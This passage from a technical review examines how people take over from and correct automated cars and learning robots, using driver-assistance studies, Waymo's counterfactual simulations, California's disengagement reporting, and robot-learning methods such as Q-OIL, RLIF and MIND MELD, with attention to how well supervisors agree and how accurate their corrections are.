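The share of driving time under some form of intervention fell from 54.7% with the standard version to 23.0% with the adaptive one. Part of this drop comes from how the researchers counted interventions. With the standard version, a driver who wanted to go 5 km/h above the limit had to enter that setting again on every drive. The adaptive version saved the setting, and only new changes counted as interventions. Pedal use, which the researchers counted the same way for both versions, fell from 22.3% to 12.0% of driving time. Everyone tried the standard version first, so practice may account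 for some of the improvement.

The experiment gives good reason to learn one person's preferences on one road when the developer already knows that the takeovers express preferences. The simulated route contained no situations outside the function's scope, so Schwager and colleagues could treat every intervention as voluntary. They did not filter out accidental inputs, and drivers found it irritating to undo what the car had learned from them. Pooling such data from a whole fleet is harder to justify, because the resulting policy would mix many drivers' preferences, and the commuting study suggests that a preference for speeding would be among the most common.

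### Errors that nobody corrects

Logs don't record missed takeovers, so the evidence on them is mostly indirect and comes from studies of how attention changes as drivers get used to automation. *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), an article from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports on ten people who drove a Volvo with steering and speed assistance. After a month, they were more than three times as likely to show signs of inattention as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. These are the corrected figures, which the researchers calculated after finding errors in their video coding.

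A later study, *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. It examined the reminders that Autopilot gives when it senses no turning force on the wheel. A reminder begins with a message and a flashing light. If the driver does not respond, the car adds sounds, then eventually slows down and disables Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

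Between the first and fourth weeks, the estimated rate of reminders that stopped at the first stage rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while the rate of escalated reminders fell from 4.2 to 1.5. The share of time drivers had no hands on the wheel around first-stage reminders rose by 33 percentage points. Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers learned how the warnings worked and used the gaps between them for other activities. Drivers responded to the reminders more quickly but paid less attention to the road.

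Neither study counted missed errors. A driver can watch the road with both hands in their lap, and in about half of the first-stage reminders the driver already had a hand on the wheel. The samples were small, and trained safety drivers may behave differently. Still, drivers who pay less attention probably catch fewer errors. If the driver in the numerical example catches 60 errors instead of 90, the number wrongly treated as approved rises from 10 to 40. A minute without a takeover in the fourth week may therefore be weaker evidence that the system drove correctly than one in the first week, although the two look the same in the log.

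Some evidence also suggests that drivers approve of the system's behaviour when they do not take over. Of the 17 commuters in the Porsche study, 13 said they were satisfied with the function's behaviour where they had not intervened, three were neutral and one disagreed. This supports treating the absence of a takeover as a sign of comfort, but drivers cannot report errors they did not notice.

### Simulating the drive without the takeover

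*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, reruns real takeovers in simulation with the automation left on. The simulation starts with the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover. Waymo feeds the recorded sensor data to the software version the car was using and simulates the car's movement for the next few seconds. It then checks whether the simulated car ever occupies the same space as another road user in the recording.

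An overlap does not always mean there would have been a collision. In an example from the paper, the car starts to slow for a pedestrian near a crosswalk. The safety driver sees that the pedestrian is not going to cross, takes over and resumes the original speed. In the simulation the car keeps slowing, and the vehicle behind appears to run into it because that vehicle had no reason to brake in the recording. When Schwall and colleagues find such an overlap, they replace the other road user's recorded movement with a model of how people brake and swerve to avoid collisions, then check again for contact.

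In more than 99.9% of cases, the simulations showed no contact. Over 6.1 million miles with safety drivers around Phoenix in 2019, they identified 29 contacts that would probably have happened without the takeover. None would have been likely to cause severe injuries.

This does not mean that 99.9% of the takeovers were unneeded. Waymo counted every time the automation switched off, and only a tiny fraction of these were related to safety. Avoiding contact is also a low standard, since a car that passes within inches of a cyclist meets it. Waymo also looked for near misses in the simulations, but the 99.9% figure does not account for them.

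The method can wrongly classify a takeover as needed or unneeded. The behaviour model gives a single response to each situation, although real people's reaction times vary, and Schwall and colleagues call the simulations "informative, but not definitive". They also apply the model only after finding an overlap, so they could miss some needed takeovers. For example, an oncoming driver might stop only because the safety driver braked. The simulation would keep that stop and might show no overlap, even if the other driver would have carried on had the automation stayed in control.

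The reliability of such results also depends on how realistic the simulator is, and companies have no common public measure of realism. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reports that Waabi, a self-driving company, gives its simulator a realism score of 99.7%, based on its own comparison of simulated and real driving. Waymo cited internal benchmarks instead.

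Waymo's more recent account of its training, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), gives takeovers a much smaller role. A learned model called the Critic searches records of fully autonomous driving for poor behaviour. Waymo then generates better alternatives as training data and tests the improvements in simulation, where the Critic checks them.

This process can find errors that a safety driver would have missed, and it does not depend on when people choose to take over. But it relies on the Critic to detect bad driving. Waymo builds the Critic, the simulator and the driving policy from the same underlying model, so all three could get the same situations wrong. A separate onboard check of the planned path and a safety review before release offer some protection.

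### Looking for the cause first

Another way to sort takeovers before training is to infer why they happened. *DRARL* (2025), short for "disengagement-reason-augmented reinforcement learning", does this with takeovers from real robotaxis. A model estimates whether the situation was unfamiliar to the driving policy. If not, the method treats the takeover as casual and leaves the policy unchanged. If so, it creates simulated situations with the same presumed cause and trains the policy on them, so a single takeover can supply many practice cases. In the reported tests, the retrained policy handled the original cases and similar ones without becoming overly cautious.

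Such a filter should remove many takeovers by drivers who were leaving the highway or just felt like driving. However, a policy can make errors in familiar situations. If it has learned to follow other cars too closely on ordinary roads, the filter might misclassify a justified takeover as casual.

For driver assistance, Schwager and colleagues cite earlier work in which neural networks distinguished takeovers made necessary by the system's limits from those that drivers chose to make. They also suggest learning only from interventions that a driver repeats at the same place. This would filter out most accidental inputs, but it is better suited to learning preferences than to correcting safety errors, because a dangerous error may occur only once.

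### What California's disengagement counts measure

California long required companies that test self-driving cars to report their disengagements, and people have used the totals to compare systems. In February, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (2026) published the last annual figures before the state changed its rules, reporting more than 9 million test miles for the year to November 2025.

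The robotaxi developer Nuro reported 103 disengagements in 210,544 miles in 2024 and 244 in 157,561 miles in 2025. The rate rose from one every 2,044 miles to one every 646. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, pointed to this increase as a bad sign for a robotaxi service that Nuro was planning with Uber and Lucid.

Worse software, harder routes or more cautious safety drivers could all produce this change. Robohub (2019) noted that companies count disengagements differently and train their safety drivers to take over if they feel at all uncomfortable. The totals combine needed and unneeded takeovers and leave out missed ones, so a driver's inattention can make a system look better. In the numerical example, the driver who catches 60 errors instead of 90 takes over 258 times instead of 288.

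Sources even disagree about what the old rule covered. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the 2026 changes, describes the rule as covering any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary and routine ones. Schwall and colleagues, writing for Waymo in 2020, understood the state's definition to cover only certain safety-relevant disengagements. If companies interpreted the rule differently, comparing their disengagement totals makes little sense.

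California approved new rules on April 28, 2026, and is phasing some of them in. The rules drop disengagement reporting, which the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) says "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Instead, a company must report when a test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. Companies had argued for this narrower measure. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) also lists immobilised vehicles and hard braking among the new reporting categories. The exact duties depend on the permit type and whether the vehicle needs a driver, according to law firm Covington's summary, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

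The new measure should exclude most takeovers for convenience or caution, but the company has to decide why the driver took over before it reports anything. Companies also may not count a bad decision by the car as a malfunction when nothing has broken, in which case the reports will omit some of the takeovers that matter most for training a policy. Reports of hard braking might reveal some of those errors, including ones that the test driver missed.

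## What robot operators do when they correct

Researchers can rarely tell from real road logs how good a correction was, because nobody knows what the best response would have been. With simulated robots, they can test this more directly by training a strong policy for the same task and scoring every human action against it. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Washington and the Toyota Research Institute, took this approach.

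Eight people who already knew how to operate robots remotely each supervised a simulated arm as it learned three pick-and-place and assembly tasks. The 24 training runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps, and people controlled the arm for about 40,000 of them. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the reinforcement-learning system the arm used, which rewards the robot only for completing the task. The operator can take over at any time with a SpaceMouse, a knob that moves the gripper in the direction the person pushes it.

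For each task, Teegavarapu and colleagues separately trained a reference policy and its value function. With a single reward at the end, the value of a situation is roughly γ^d, where d is the number of steps the best policy would still need and γ is the discount factor, set to 0.99 in this study. A situation 20 steps from the goal therefore has a value of about 0.82, and one 30 steps away about 0.74. Taking the logarithm converts a value back into a number of steps, so the researchers could estimate how many steps each human action saved or wasted.

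### Takeovers follow lost progress

Teegavarapu and colleagues found that takeovers were tied much more closely to the robot's recent progress than to the quality of its current action. They measured action quality by dividing the value of the robot's action by the value of the best action in the same situation. This ratio was nearly the same whether or not the person intervened. They measured progress as the change in value over the preceding steps. For every participant and on every task, the robot had made less progress just before takeovers than at other times.

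However, the ratio had little room to vary, because a wasted step lowers the value by only about 1%. A gripper can hover uselessly for dozens of steps without any single action looking much worse than the best one. The result suggests that people react to something longer than a single action. It doesn't prove the paper's conclusion that they rely on memory, since a gripper jammed against the side of a bin may look wrong even in a still image.

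Teegavarapu and colleagues turned the finding into a progress-aware gate:

P(takeover at step t) = α if V(t) − V(t − k) < δ, and β otherwise

Here V(t) is the reference value of the situation at step t, k is the number of steps the gate looks back, and δ is the threshold for too little progress. The probabilities α and β account for people sometimes waiting when progress is poor or taking over when it is good. The researchers tried values of k from 1 to 32 and chose the single set of parameters that best predicted human interventions across all tasks and participants. The best values were k = 9 and δ = −0.158.

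Because the threshold is negative, the robot has to get further from the goal to cross it. At γ = 0.99, a drop of that size corresponds to going from 35 steps away from the goal to about 60 within nine steps, as might happen if the gripper dropped the object. The paper describes the trigger as stalled progress, but a robot that stopped would not cross this threshold.

The table compares the gate's predictions on held-out human data with those of two alternatives. Precision is the share of flagged steps at which a person intervened, and recall is the share of interventions that the gate flagged. The last column follows from these figures and the human intervention rate of about 8%.

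| Gate | Precision | Recall | Share of steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress over the last nine steps | 0.175 | 0.606 | 29% |
| Quality of the current action | 0.114 | 0.449 | 33% |
| Random, at the human rate | 0.084 | 0.084 | 8% |

The progress-aware gate is the best of the three, but it still raises nearly five false alarms for every correct one. The action-based gate also beats chance, so the quality of the current action carries some information. Teegavarapu and colleagues say they also used held-out data to choose the settings. If they scored the gate on that same data, its scores are slightly inflated, although a gate with so few settings cannot overfit much.

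A more serious concern is that the study's protocol may have produced part of the timing result. Under the protocol, participants intervened when they judged that the robot was unsuccessful or making insufficient progress. People who have just learned to watch for insufficient progress will tend to take over when they see it.

A small change in how a task is described can affect how often parents take over from their children. In *When Bayesians take over*, Shachnai, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues watched 60 parents while their four- and five-year-olds put on unfamiliar hockey gear. Half the parents read a note saying that dressing builds skills such as problem-solving. The others read that it would help the child engage with the museum where the study took place. Parents who had read about skills took over less often.

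### Why people wait, and what they miss

Teegavarapu and colleagues cite this work because it offers a reason for people to respond to a run of failures. In the model that Shachnai and colleagues propose, the parent does not know how skilled the child is and lowers their estimate after each failed attempt. Waiting has a cost, but a child who succeeds alone gains more than one whose parent finishes the job. The parent should then take over as soon as

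p × (reward if the child succeeds − reward if the parent takes over) < cost of waiting for one more attempt

where p is the parent's current estimate that the next attempt will succeed. Suppose the rewards are 10 and 6, and each attempt costs 0.5. The parent should wait while p is at least 0.125. If p starts at 1/2 and falls to 1/3, 1/4 and so on with each failure, the parent takes over after the seventh. The seventh attempt was no worse than the first, so a gate that looked only at the latest attempt would find nothing special about it.

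Robot operators describe similar reasoning. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people watched a simulated tracked robot explore tunnels and could redirect it once in each of four missions. Novices often said they stepped in because the robot had stopped or was stuck near a wall. More experienced operators gave it longer to free itself. One participant waited 10 to 20 seconds because the robot sometimes solved the problem in that time.

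One of the four missions shows the drawback of watching for stalls. The robot didn't get stuck, but late in the mission it took a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a shorter, unexplored one. Only a few participants noticed, and on that mission the robot covered more ground when left alone than when people redirected it. If people mainly respond to stalls, their takeovers will underrepresent errors in which the robot keeps moving towards the wrong place.

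People do correct a smoothly moving robot when its mistake is obvious enough, though they may do so very late. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise a real robot arm as it placed coloured shapes into matching holes. People could grab the arm and guide it whenever they saw fit, so the instructions did not direct their attention to progress. The arm followed a planned path to its target, whether or not the target was correct. When its movements were direct or made its destination easy to guess, people typically intervened in the last sixth of the path or later.

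The arm's track record also affected when participants stepped in. Half of them supervised an arm that would have succeeded in 75% of attempts without help, and the other half supervised one that would have succeeded in 25%.

| | More competent arm | Less competent arm |
|---|---|---|
| Path remaining at the correction (direct or easily read motion) | 14–16% | 4–5% |
| Failures that people did not correct | 2.8% | 11.3% |
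| Successes that people corrected anyway | 9.8% | 2.0% |

Wang and colleagues had expected people to trust the better arm and intervene later. Parents in the hockey experiment did take over less from children they considered skilled. The researchers suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and are more lenient with a poor one. Fatigue might also explain some of the difference, since the less competent arm needed about 48 corrections in a session of 64 attempts. A gate with one fixed progress threshold cannot reproduce this effect, whatever its cause.

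*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) tested which features of the motion predict a takeover, using a larger dataset from the same kind of experiment, with 120 people and 3,585 corrections. A neural network given seven features predicted takeovers better than one given only a measure of path efficiency. Removing information about whether the arm was heading straight for the goal made some predictions worse, but removing the arm's distance from the goal made them better.

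These results partly support the progress account, since heading towards the goal is a form of progress. People may care more about whether the robot is getting closer than about how far it has to go. The paper also concludes that takeover decisions depend on the robot's earlier movements. However, both networks received the whole path, so comparing them shows the value of using several cues but does not test the role of earlier movements.

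### How good the corrections are

To grade an operator's action, Teegavarapu and colleagues calculated a suboptimality score:

suboptimality = steps to the goal after the person's action / steps to the goal after the best action

If the best action leaves the robot 20 steps from the goal and the operator's action leaves it 30 steps away, the score is 1.5. Both counts assume that the best policy takes over afterwards. That policy is the reference and scores 1.00 by definition. Corrections averaged 3.16 and human demonstrations 1.91.

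An average of 3.16 is surprisingly high for single actions. Suppose a move in the wrong direction wastes one step and takes another to undo. That mistake scores 22/20, or 1.1, with 20 steps to go, and 4/2, or 2, with two steps to go. The average is therefore probably high largely because of actions near the goal, mistakes that are hard to undo, such as dropping the object, or errors in the value function. It does not mean that corrections made the tasks take three times as long.

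The gap between corrections and demonstrations is more informative, because the same distortions can affect both. But it may overstate how much worse people are at correcting. A correction begins after the robot has got into trouble, perhaps with the object at an awkward angle. The best action may be harder to find from that position than in an ordinary demonstration.

Teegavarapu and colleagues also scored whole stretches of human control by dividing the number of steps the robot got closer to the goal by the number of steps the person took. If an operator takes 20 steps and brings the robot from 60 steps away to 50, the score is 0.5. A score of 1 matches the reference policy, and a negative score means the robot ended up further from the goal.

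In 83.0% of these stretches, people made slower progress than the reference. That is not very worrying by itself, because anyone even slightly short of perfect scores below 1. The negative scores, in 30.1% of the stretches, are more troubling. Backing away from an object before trying a new grasp would not by itself explain them, because a necessary retreat would count as progress under an accurate reference. However, the learned reference may be inaccurate. If it were optimal, nobody could score above 1, so any of the remaining 17% of stretches that did would show that it contains errors.

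For training, the most important question is whether the person did better than the robot would have. The human action had a higher reference value than the robot's own action in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant, so the least reliable operator was barely better than chance. Amin and colleagues mark every corrective action as good in π∗0.6. Doing the same here would, by this measure, have marked as good an action no better than the robot's in roughly 30% to 48% of corrections. The expert operators in π∗0.6 may have done better than these participants.

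Some of the low scores may reflect a different plan instead of poor skill. When Teegavarapu and colleagues compared human corrections with what the fully trained policy would do in the same situations, the policy's actions had equal or higher values. Yet both the people and the policy completed the tasks about 70% to 80% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the tasks having more than one solution. A policy may be learning to grasp an object from the left while the operator, who cannot see this, keeps steering the gripper to the right. Either grasp would work, but a reference trained mostly on grasps from the left may give a low value to a competent approach from the right.

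The controls may also have lowered the scores. Participants watched two camera views on a screen and could move the gripper along three axes and open or close it, but could not rotate it. Teegavarapu and colleagues left out rotation to make timely takeovers easier, which may have worked. But if the reference policy could rotate the gripper, or if people had fuller control when they recorded the demonstrations, some of the gap comes from the interface.

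In the experiments with the real arm, people guided the robot by hand and typically released it very close to the intended hole. This suggests that people can correct a robot accurately when the goal is clear and they can move it directly. The result doesn't contradict the poor scores from the simulated tasks, because it measures where the correction ended, not how efficiently it got there. Wang and colleagues also found that people who applied more force tended to place the shape more precisely, although the relationship was weak.

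In the tunnel study, Jiang and colleagues judged each redirection by running the simulation forward and measuring how much new ground the robot covered. Redirections by intermediate and experienced operators increased coverage, while those by novices made no significant difference compared with leaving the robot alone. Some novices sent the robot into the narrow tunnel that was causing the trouble. The study had only five experienced operators. It also let each person intervene only once per mission, so it can't show whether novices would have recovered from a bad first choice.

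### Testing algorithms on simulated supervisors

Experiments with people are slow, so researchers often develop algorithms with a simulated supervisor, a program that decides when to take over and what to do. If its decisions differ from a person's, researchers may choose the wrong algorithm.

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows how much the gate, the rule for when a supervisor takes over, can matter. The RLIF method learns to avoid situations that lead to takeovers instead of copying the corrections. In the main tests, RLIF's simulated supervisor usually took over when the supervisor's action had a clearly higher value than the robot's. HG-DAgger's supervisor took over when the two actions differed by more than a set amount. Luo and colleagues also tested both methods with takeovers at random moments. The table gives average scores for a simulated hand rotating a pen, where 100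 matches a reference expert.

| Method | Takeovers that respond to the robot's actions | Random takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| RLIF | 77.8 | 35.1 |
| HG-DAgger | 54.0 | 37.7 |
| DAgger | 40.9 | 43.5 |
| Behaviour cloning (no takeovers) | 54.1 | 54.1 |

RLIF falls from first place to last when takeovers are random, although the three interactive methods in that column differ little compared with the variation between runs. On a simulated hopping robot, however, RLIF stayed well ahead of HG-DAgger with either kind of takeover. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their value-based gate may not represent real people, and they also tested RLIF with a human operator on a real robot.

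Teegavarapu and colleagues checked simulated supervisors against human ones. Four participants supervised six learning methods on two simulated tasks, for a total of 48 runs, and the methods were ranked by their final success rates. The researchers then repeated the comparison with simulated supervisors that used the progress-aware, action-based and random gates from the prediction test. With all three gates, the corrections came from a partly trained policy that succeeded about 50% to 70% of the time. Takeover lengths came from the human data, excluding the longest quarter.

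The progress-aware gate ranked the six methods in the same order as the people did (a rank correlation of 1.0). The other two gates changed the order. Random takeovers made the system of Luo, Xu and colleagues look better, and the action-based gate favoured HG-DAgger. A researcher who used either gate could have chosen a different existing method to build on.

Six methods can be ranked in 720 ways, so an exact match is unlikely to be pure luck, but the test is less demanding than it sounds. Two of the six methods are versions of Q-OIL, the paper's own algorithm, which uses corrections to guide exploration. Two others, RLIF and the system of Luo, Xu and colleagues, failed to learn within the allotted steps when people supervised, so only a small difference may separate them. With only four people and two tasks, a few unusual runs could also have changed the human ranking. The researchers had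 tuned the gate on data from the same kind of tasks, and the gate can reproduce the order without predicting the actual success rates.

Even so, the results with people are a reason for caution about rankings from simulation. RLIF beat HG-DAgger throughout the RLIF paper's main simulated comparison, but with the four human supervisors, HG-DAgger made some progress and RLIF made none. The tasks were different and the training runs were short, at 8,000 and 12,000 steps, so this does not show that HG-DAgger is generally better.

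The quality of the simulated corrections also affects the results. When Teegavarapu and colleagues used a simulated supervisor that always succeeded, most methods learned well and HG-DAgger was competitive. Q-OIL's lead grew as the corrections got worse. Similarly, when Luo and colleagues tested the pen task, HG-DAgger's score fell from 73.5 with a strong simulated expert to 28.5 with a very weak one, while RLIF's fell from 88.5 to 64.0. Tests with a near-perfect supervisor can therefore make copying corrections look safer than it is when people make them.

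A partly trained policy is a more realistic stand-in for a person, but it may make different mistakes. It might fumble a grasp it has not yet mastered, while a skilled operator might use a different grasp well. Teegavarapu and colleagues matched the simulated supervisor's success rate to that of people, but this does not ensure that the simulation also reproduces this kind of disagreement about how to do the task.

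## How much people differ from each other and from themselves

Two competent operators may correct the same robot in different ways, and one operator may correct it differently from day to day. How much this harms training depends largely on whether the differences average out as the data grows.

A policy that behaviour cloning trains to minimise squared error learns roughly the average of the actions people took in similar situations. Suppose several supervisors steer around the same parked car. Each recorded steering angle is then

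recorded angle = best angle + shared error + personal habit + random error

Everyone makes the shared error, for example by turning too sharply because everyone reacts late. A personal habit is constant for one supervisor but differs between supervisors. The random error changes every time. If P supervisors contribute equally to N corrections, the expected squared error of the average is

(shared error)² + (variance of habits) / P + (variance of random errors) / N

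If everyone shares an error of 3 degrees, individual habits vary with a standard deviation of 6 degrees, and random errors have a standard deviation of 10 degrees, then the average of 10,000 corrections from four people is typically wrong by about 4.2 degrees. Ten times as many corrections from the same four people would barely change this. Recruiting 40 people would reduce the error to about 3.1 degrees, but no amount of data would bring it below the shared 3 degrees.

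Changes within a person can be random or shared with other supervisors. Random day-to-day variation in a supervisor's habits averages out over recordings from many days, but the change becomes a shared error if all supervisors grow less attentive as they get used to a system. Errors may also differ in size between dimensions of the action, such as steering and braking, so each needs its own calculation.

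Averaging different supervisors' actions can produce an action worse than any of them. If half the supervisors pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average action is to drive straight into it. More data only makes the estimate of that average more precise, so the policy has to be able to represent both choices.

### Whether supervisors agree on when to take over

To measure agreement, researchers need several people to judge the same scene. Road logs cannot provide this because each takeover in a collection such as *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* involves only one driver. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how well drivers agree on whether, or when, to take over in a particular scene.

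Drivers vary widely in how quickly they take over after a request. Liang and colleagues list seven conditions in which drivers were watching a video and received different kinds of warning. The average takeover times differed by at most 0.54 seconds between conditions, while the standard deviations within conditions ranged from 0.80 to 1.33 seconds. The range can be much wider when the request is not urgent. Wang and Zhou cite a 2017 study by Eriksson and Stanton in which times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. But all these drivers had been told to take over, so the figures don't show whether they would have chosen to.

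The tunnel study by Jiang and colleagues comes closest to measuring how much people differ in when they take over. All 27 participants watched the same recordings of the robot until they stepped in, so differences in timing on a given mission came from the people. Jiang and colleagues did not calculate a coefficient of agreement, but their analysis of variance gives a rough idea of how much people agreed. Differences between the four missions account for about 30% of the variation in timing, and differences between levels of expertise for about 7%. About 62% is unexplained, which corresponds to a standard deviation of nearly two minutes. This unexplained variation includes both lasting differences between people of similar expertise and inconsistency within each person, and the published analysis does not separate them.

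Agreement among operators does not guarantee quality. Novices varied less in their timing than more experienced operators did, apparently because the novices reacted to obvious signs such as a stopped robot. Experienced operators varied less in where they sent the robot. A developer who gave more weight to operators who agree with one another would therefore favour novices on timing and experienced operators on direction.

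Asking supervisors how confident they are would not solve this. Among the 19 participants who rated their confidence, novices averaged 7.0 out of 10, experienced operators 6.8 and intermediate operators 4.2. Yet the novices' redirections had not done significantly better than leaving the robot alone, while the intermediate operators' redirections had helped.

A small study found very little agreement among people about when to interrupt a software agent. Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, had three annotators independently review an AI agent's 56-action attempt to fix a bug and mark where someone should have interrupted it. Working from the same written instructions, they flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions, and no action was on all three lists.

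The usual measure of agreement between two people is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. The two annotators who agreed most gave the same verdict on 48 of the 56 actions, or 86%. But both left most actions unflagged, so they would have agreed on about 78% by chance, and their kappa was only 0.35. The other two pairs scored 0.09 and −0.18. Takeovers are also rare compared with the time spent watching, so raw percentage agreement would make supervisors look more consistent than they are.

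Modgil's study covers a single run and counts two flags one action apart as a disagreement. One annotator also had to start again after flagging 53 of the 56 actions, having apparently misunderstood the task. Drivers might agree much more about a car drifting towards a barrier. Still, the result is a good reason to measure agreement before treating one person's takeover times as correct. A driving simulator would suit this well because many drivers could face the same scene using a real steering wheel. Researchers could then count takeovers within, say, a second of each other as agreement.

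### Estimating each person's habits

If a supervisor's habits are stable, a developer can try to estimate them and remove their effect. *MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues, 2022) did this with people who taught a simulated car to reach a large orange ball without hitting obstacles. As in DAgger, the person's steering wheel did not control the car, so the data are labels rather than takeovers.

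The method works as follows:

1. Everyone labels the same recorded drives, some successful and some not. For these calibration tasks, a path planner and a controller calculate the correct steering angle at every moment.
2. One neural network processes a person's labels from shortly before to shortly after each moment. A second combines the result with a vector, a short list of numbers that represents the person's habits, and predicts the difference between the correct label and the one the person gave.
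3. A third network tries to recover the person's vector from the processed labels and the predicted difference. The researchers train all the parts together, which pushes each vector to carry information about how that person labels.
4. For someone new, the networks stay fixed. The person's vector starts at the average of the earlier ones, and the algorithm adjusts it to fit their calibration labels.

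From then on, the method adds the predicted difference to each label the person gives, and DAgger trains on the result. If someone habitually turns the wheel 20% too far and gives a label of 60 degrees, the predicted difference should be about −10 degrees. Including later labels helps with people who react late, because the steering they meant for one moment shows up slightly later in their labels.

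The networks receive only the labels, with no view of the road, so they can adjust how far and when a person steers but cannot detect that the person chose the wrong side of an obstacle.

*Data-Driven Personalization Techniques to Account for Heterogeneity in Human-Machine Interaction* (Schrum, 2023) describes a first test on artificial labellers. Each one over- or under-corrected by a random amount, and some were also consistently early or late. The method improved their labels by 61% on the calibration tasks and 55% on new ones. This was an easy test because the labellers had exactly the kinds of habit that the method is designed to detect.

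In the main experiment, 76 people supplied calibration data to train the networks, and another 42 tested the method. The method improved the calibration labels by 55% for the first group and 37.6% for the second. The second figure better indicates what a developer could expect with new supervisors.

Each of the 42 testers then taught a car using MIND MELD, ordinary DAgger and behaviour cloning, in random order. Cars trained with MIND MELD reached the ball 2.1 times as often as those trained with DAgger and 2.6 times as often as those trained with behaviour cloning. By the seventh round, every MIND MELD car had reached the ball at least once, which neither of the other methods achieved during the study. The advantage over DAgger tended to be larger for people whose labels came later (a correlation of 0.36).

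The vectors correlated moderately with people's measured habits (−0.47 for turning too far or too little, and 0.49 for labelling early or late). Because the calibration tasks have known answers, the method can also remove errors that everyone shares, which averaging cannot do. But this requires a planner that can calculate those answers, and on a public road there is often no agreed best response to compare a driver with. The method also treats any departure from the planner's answer as an error, even if it reflects a reasonable preference. Schrum lists distinguishing errors from preferences as future work.

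Schrum and colleagues assume that a person's habits stay the same across tasks and throughout the study, although they expect those habits to change over a longer period. Most of the testers were students, and the final task resembled the calibration tasks. *Reciprocal MIND MELD* (2023), a follow-up by Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay, adds a network that estimates a person's habits during teaching without correct labels. The robot then tells the person how to improve. This feedback improved people's demonstrations and, as a result, the robot's learning of new tasks, although the second improvement was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

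### Labelling without control

In the MIND MELD experiment, cars trained with ordinary DAgger finished about 12% closer to the ball, on average, than cars trained by behaviour cloning. Laskey and colleagues had found the reverse with a robot arm, where policies trained partly on labels of the robot's own runs succeeded less often than those trained only on demonstrations. The researchers call demonstrations human-centric sampling, because the person's actions determine which situations enter the data, and they call labelling the policy's own runs robot-centric sampling.

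Laskey and colleagues also compared robot-centric and human-centric sampling in 100 simulated grid worlds with a perfect supervisor. Robot-centric sampling did better when the learner was a simple linear model, but the two did about equally well when the learner used decision trees, which are more flexible. So in these simulations, the mistakes in the policy's runs did not harm the flexible learner when the labels were correct.

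The policies for the real arm were neural networks, which are also flexible, yet robot-centric sampling did worse. The students' labels are an obvious suspect, since they matched the students' own commands poorly: the correlation was 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for extending the arm. These correlations imply very different amounts of error. If the commands show what a person really intends, and the labels add random error to them, then

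variance of the error / variance of the commands = (1 − r²) / r²

where r is the correlation. The ratio is about 1.8 for rotation and about 20 for extension. To average out the error equally well, a developer would need about 11 times as many labels for extension as for rotation. A training method that gives the two dimensions equal weight will learn a lot of noise from one of them. And if people consistently misjudge how far the arm should move, extra labels will not help at all.

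However, label noise may not explain the whole gap. Prediction errors on held-out data were about 60% larger for the policies trained partly on labels, and the increase was similar in both dimensions. If noisy labels were the only cause, the increase should have been much greater for extension. The harder situations that follow the robot's mistakes probably contributed, although the study had only ten students, so its margins of error are wide.

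The interface could explain the different result in the driving simulator, since a steering wheel is a more natural way to label driving than a mouse is to label a robot arm's movements. The tasks and policies also differed, so neither experiment shows whether labels or demonstrations are better in general.

### Standards that change

A fixed vector of habits is least likely to describe takeover decisions well, because what a supervisor accepts may depend on how well the policy has been doing. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this effect for ratings in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. Online participants trained a virtual dog to walk to a goal by the shortest route that avoided certain squares, rating each step from −50 to 50.

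The researchers told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and for two rounds it behaved accordingly. In the third, every dog took the same acceptable but indirect route. On average, participants rated the first step of that route positively only when it improved on the dog's earlier behavior. The average rating was 9.8 from people whose dog had been bad, −18.3 from those whose dog had been alright, and −10.8 from those whose dog had been good.

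MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such ratings resemble the advantage function from reinforcement learning:

advantage of an action = value of the action − average value of what the policy now does

Suppose three actions are worth 2, 5 and 8. The middle action has an advantage of about 3 when the policy nearly always chooses the worst action, and about −3 once the policy has learned to choose the best. The researchers' learning algorithm, COACH, treats each rating as a comparison with the current policy. They used it to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours.

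Supervisors' standards for taking over may shift in a similar way to raters' standards. That would fit the robot-arm experiment in which people corrected the more competent arm earlier and interrupted more of its successes. A slow lane change might then pass without a takeover in the first round of training but prompt one in the fifth. HG-DAgger keeps the data from all rounds. If a method did this and also counted the absence of a takeover as approval, it would have opposite labels for the same manoeuvre, and more data would not resolve the conflict. Developers who recorded which version of the policy was driving could at least discount old approvals. The corrective actions should be less affected, since the best way around an obstacle does not depend on how well the policy drove earlier.

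Supervisors may intervene less as their trust grows. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) found that drivers in a simulator who trusted the automation more monitored it less closely. Such drivers may miss errors, or notice them and choose not to intervene.

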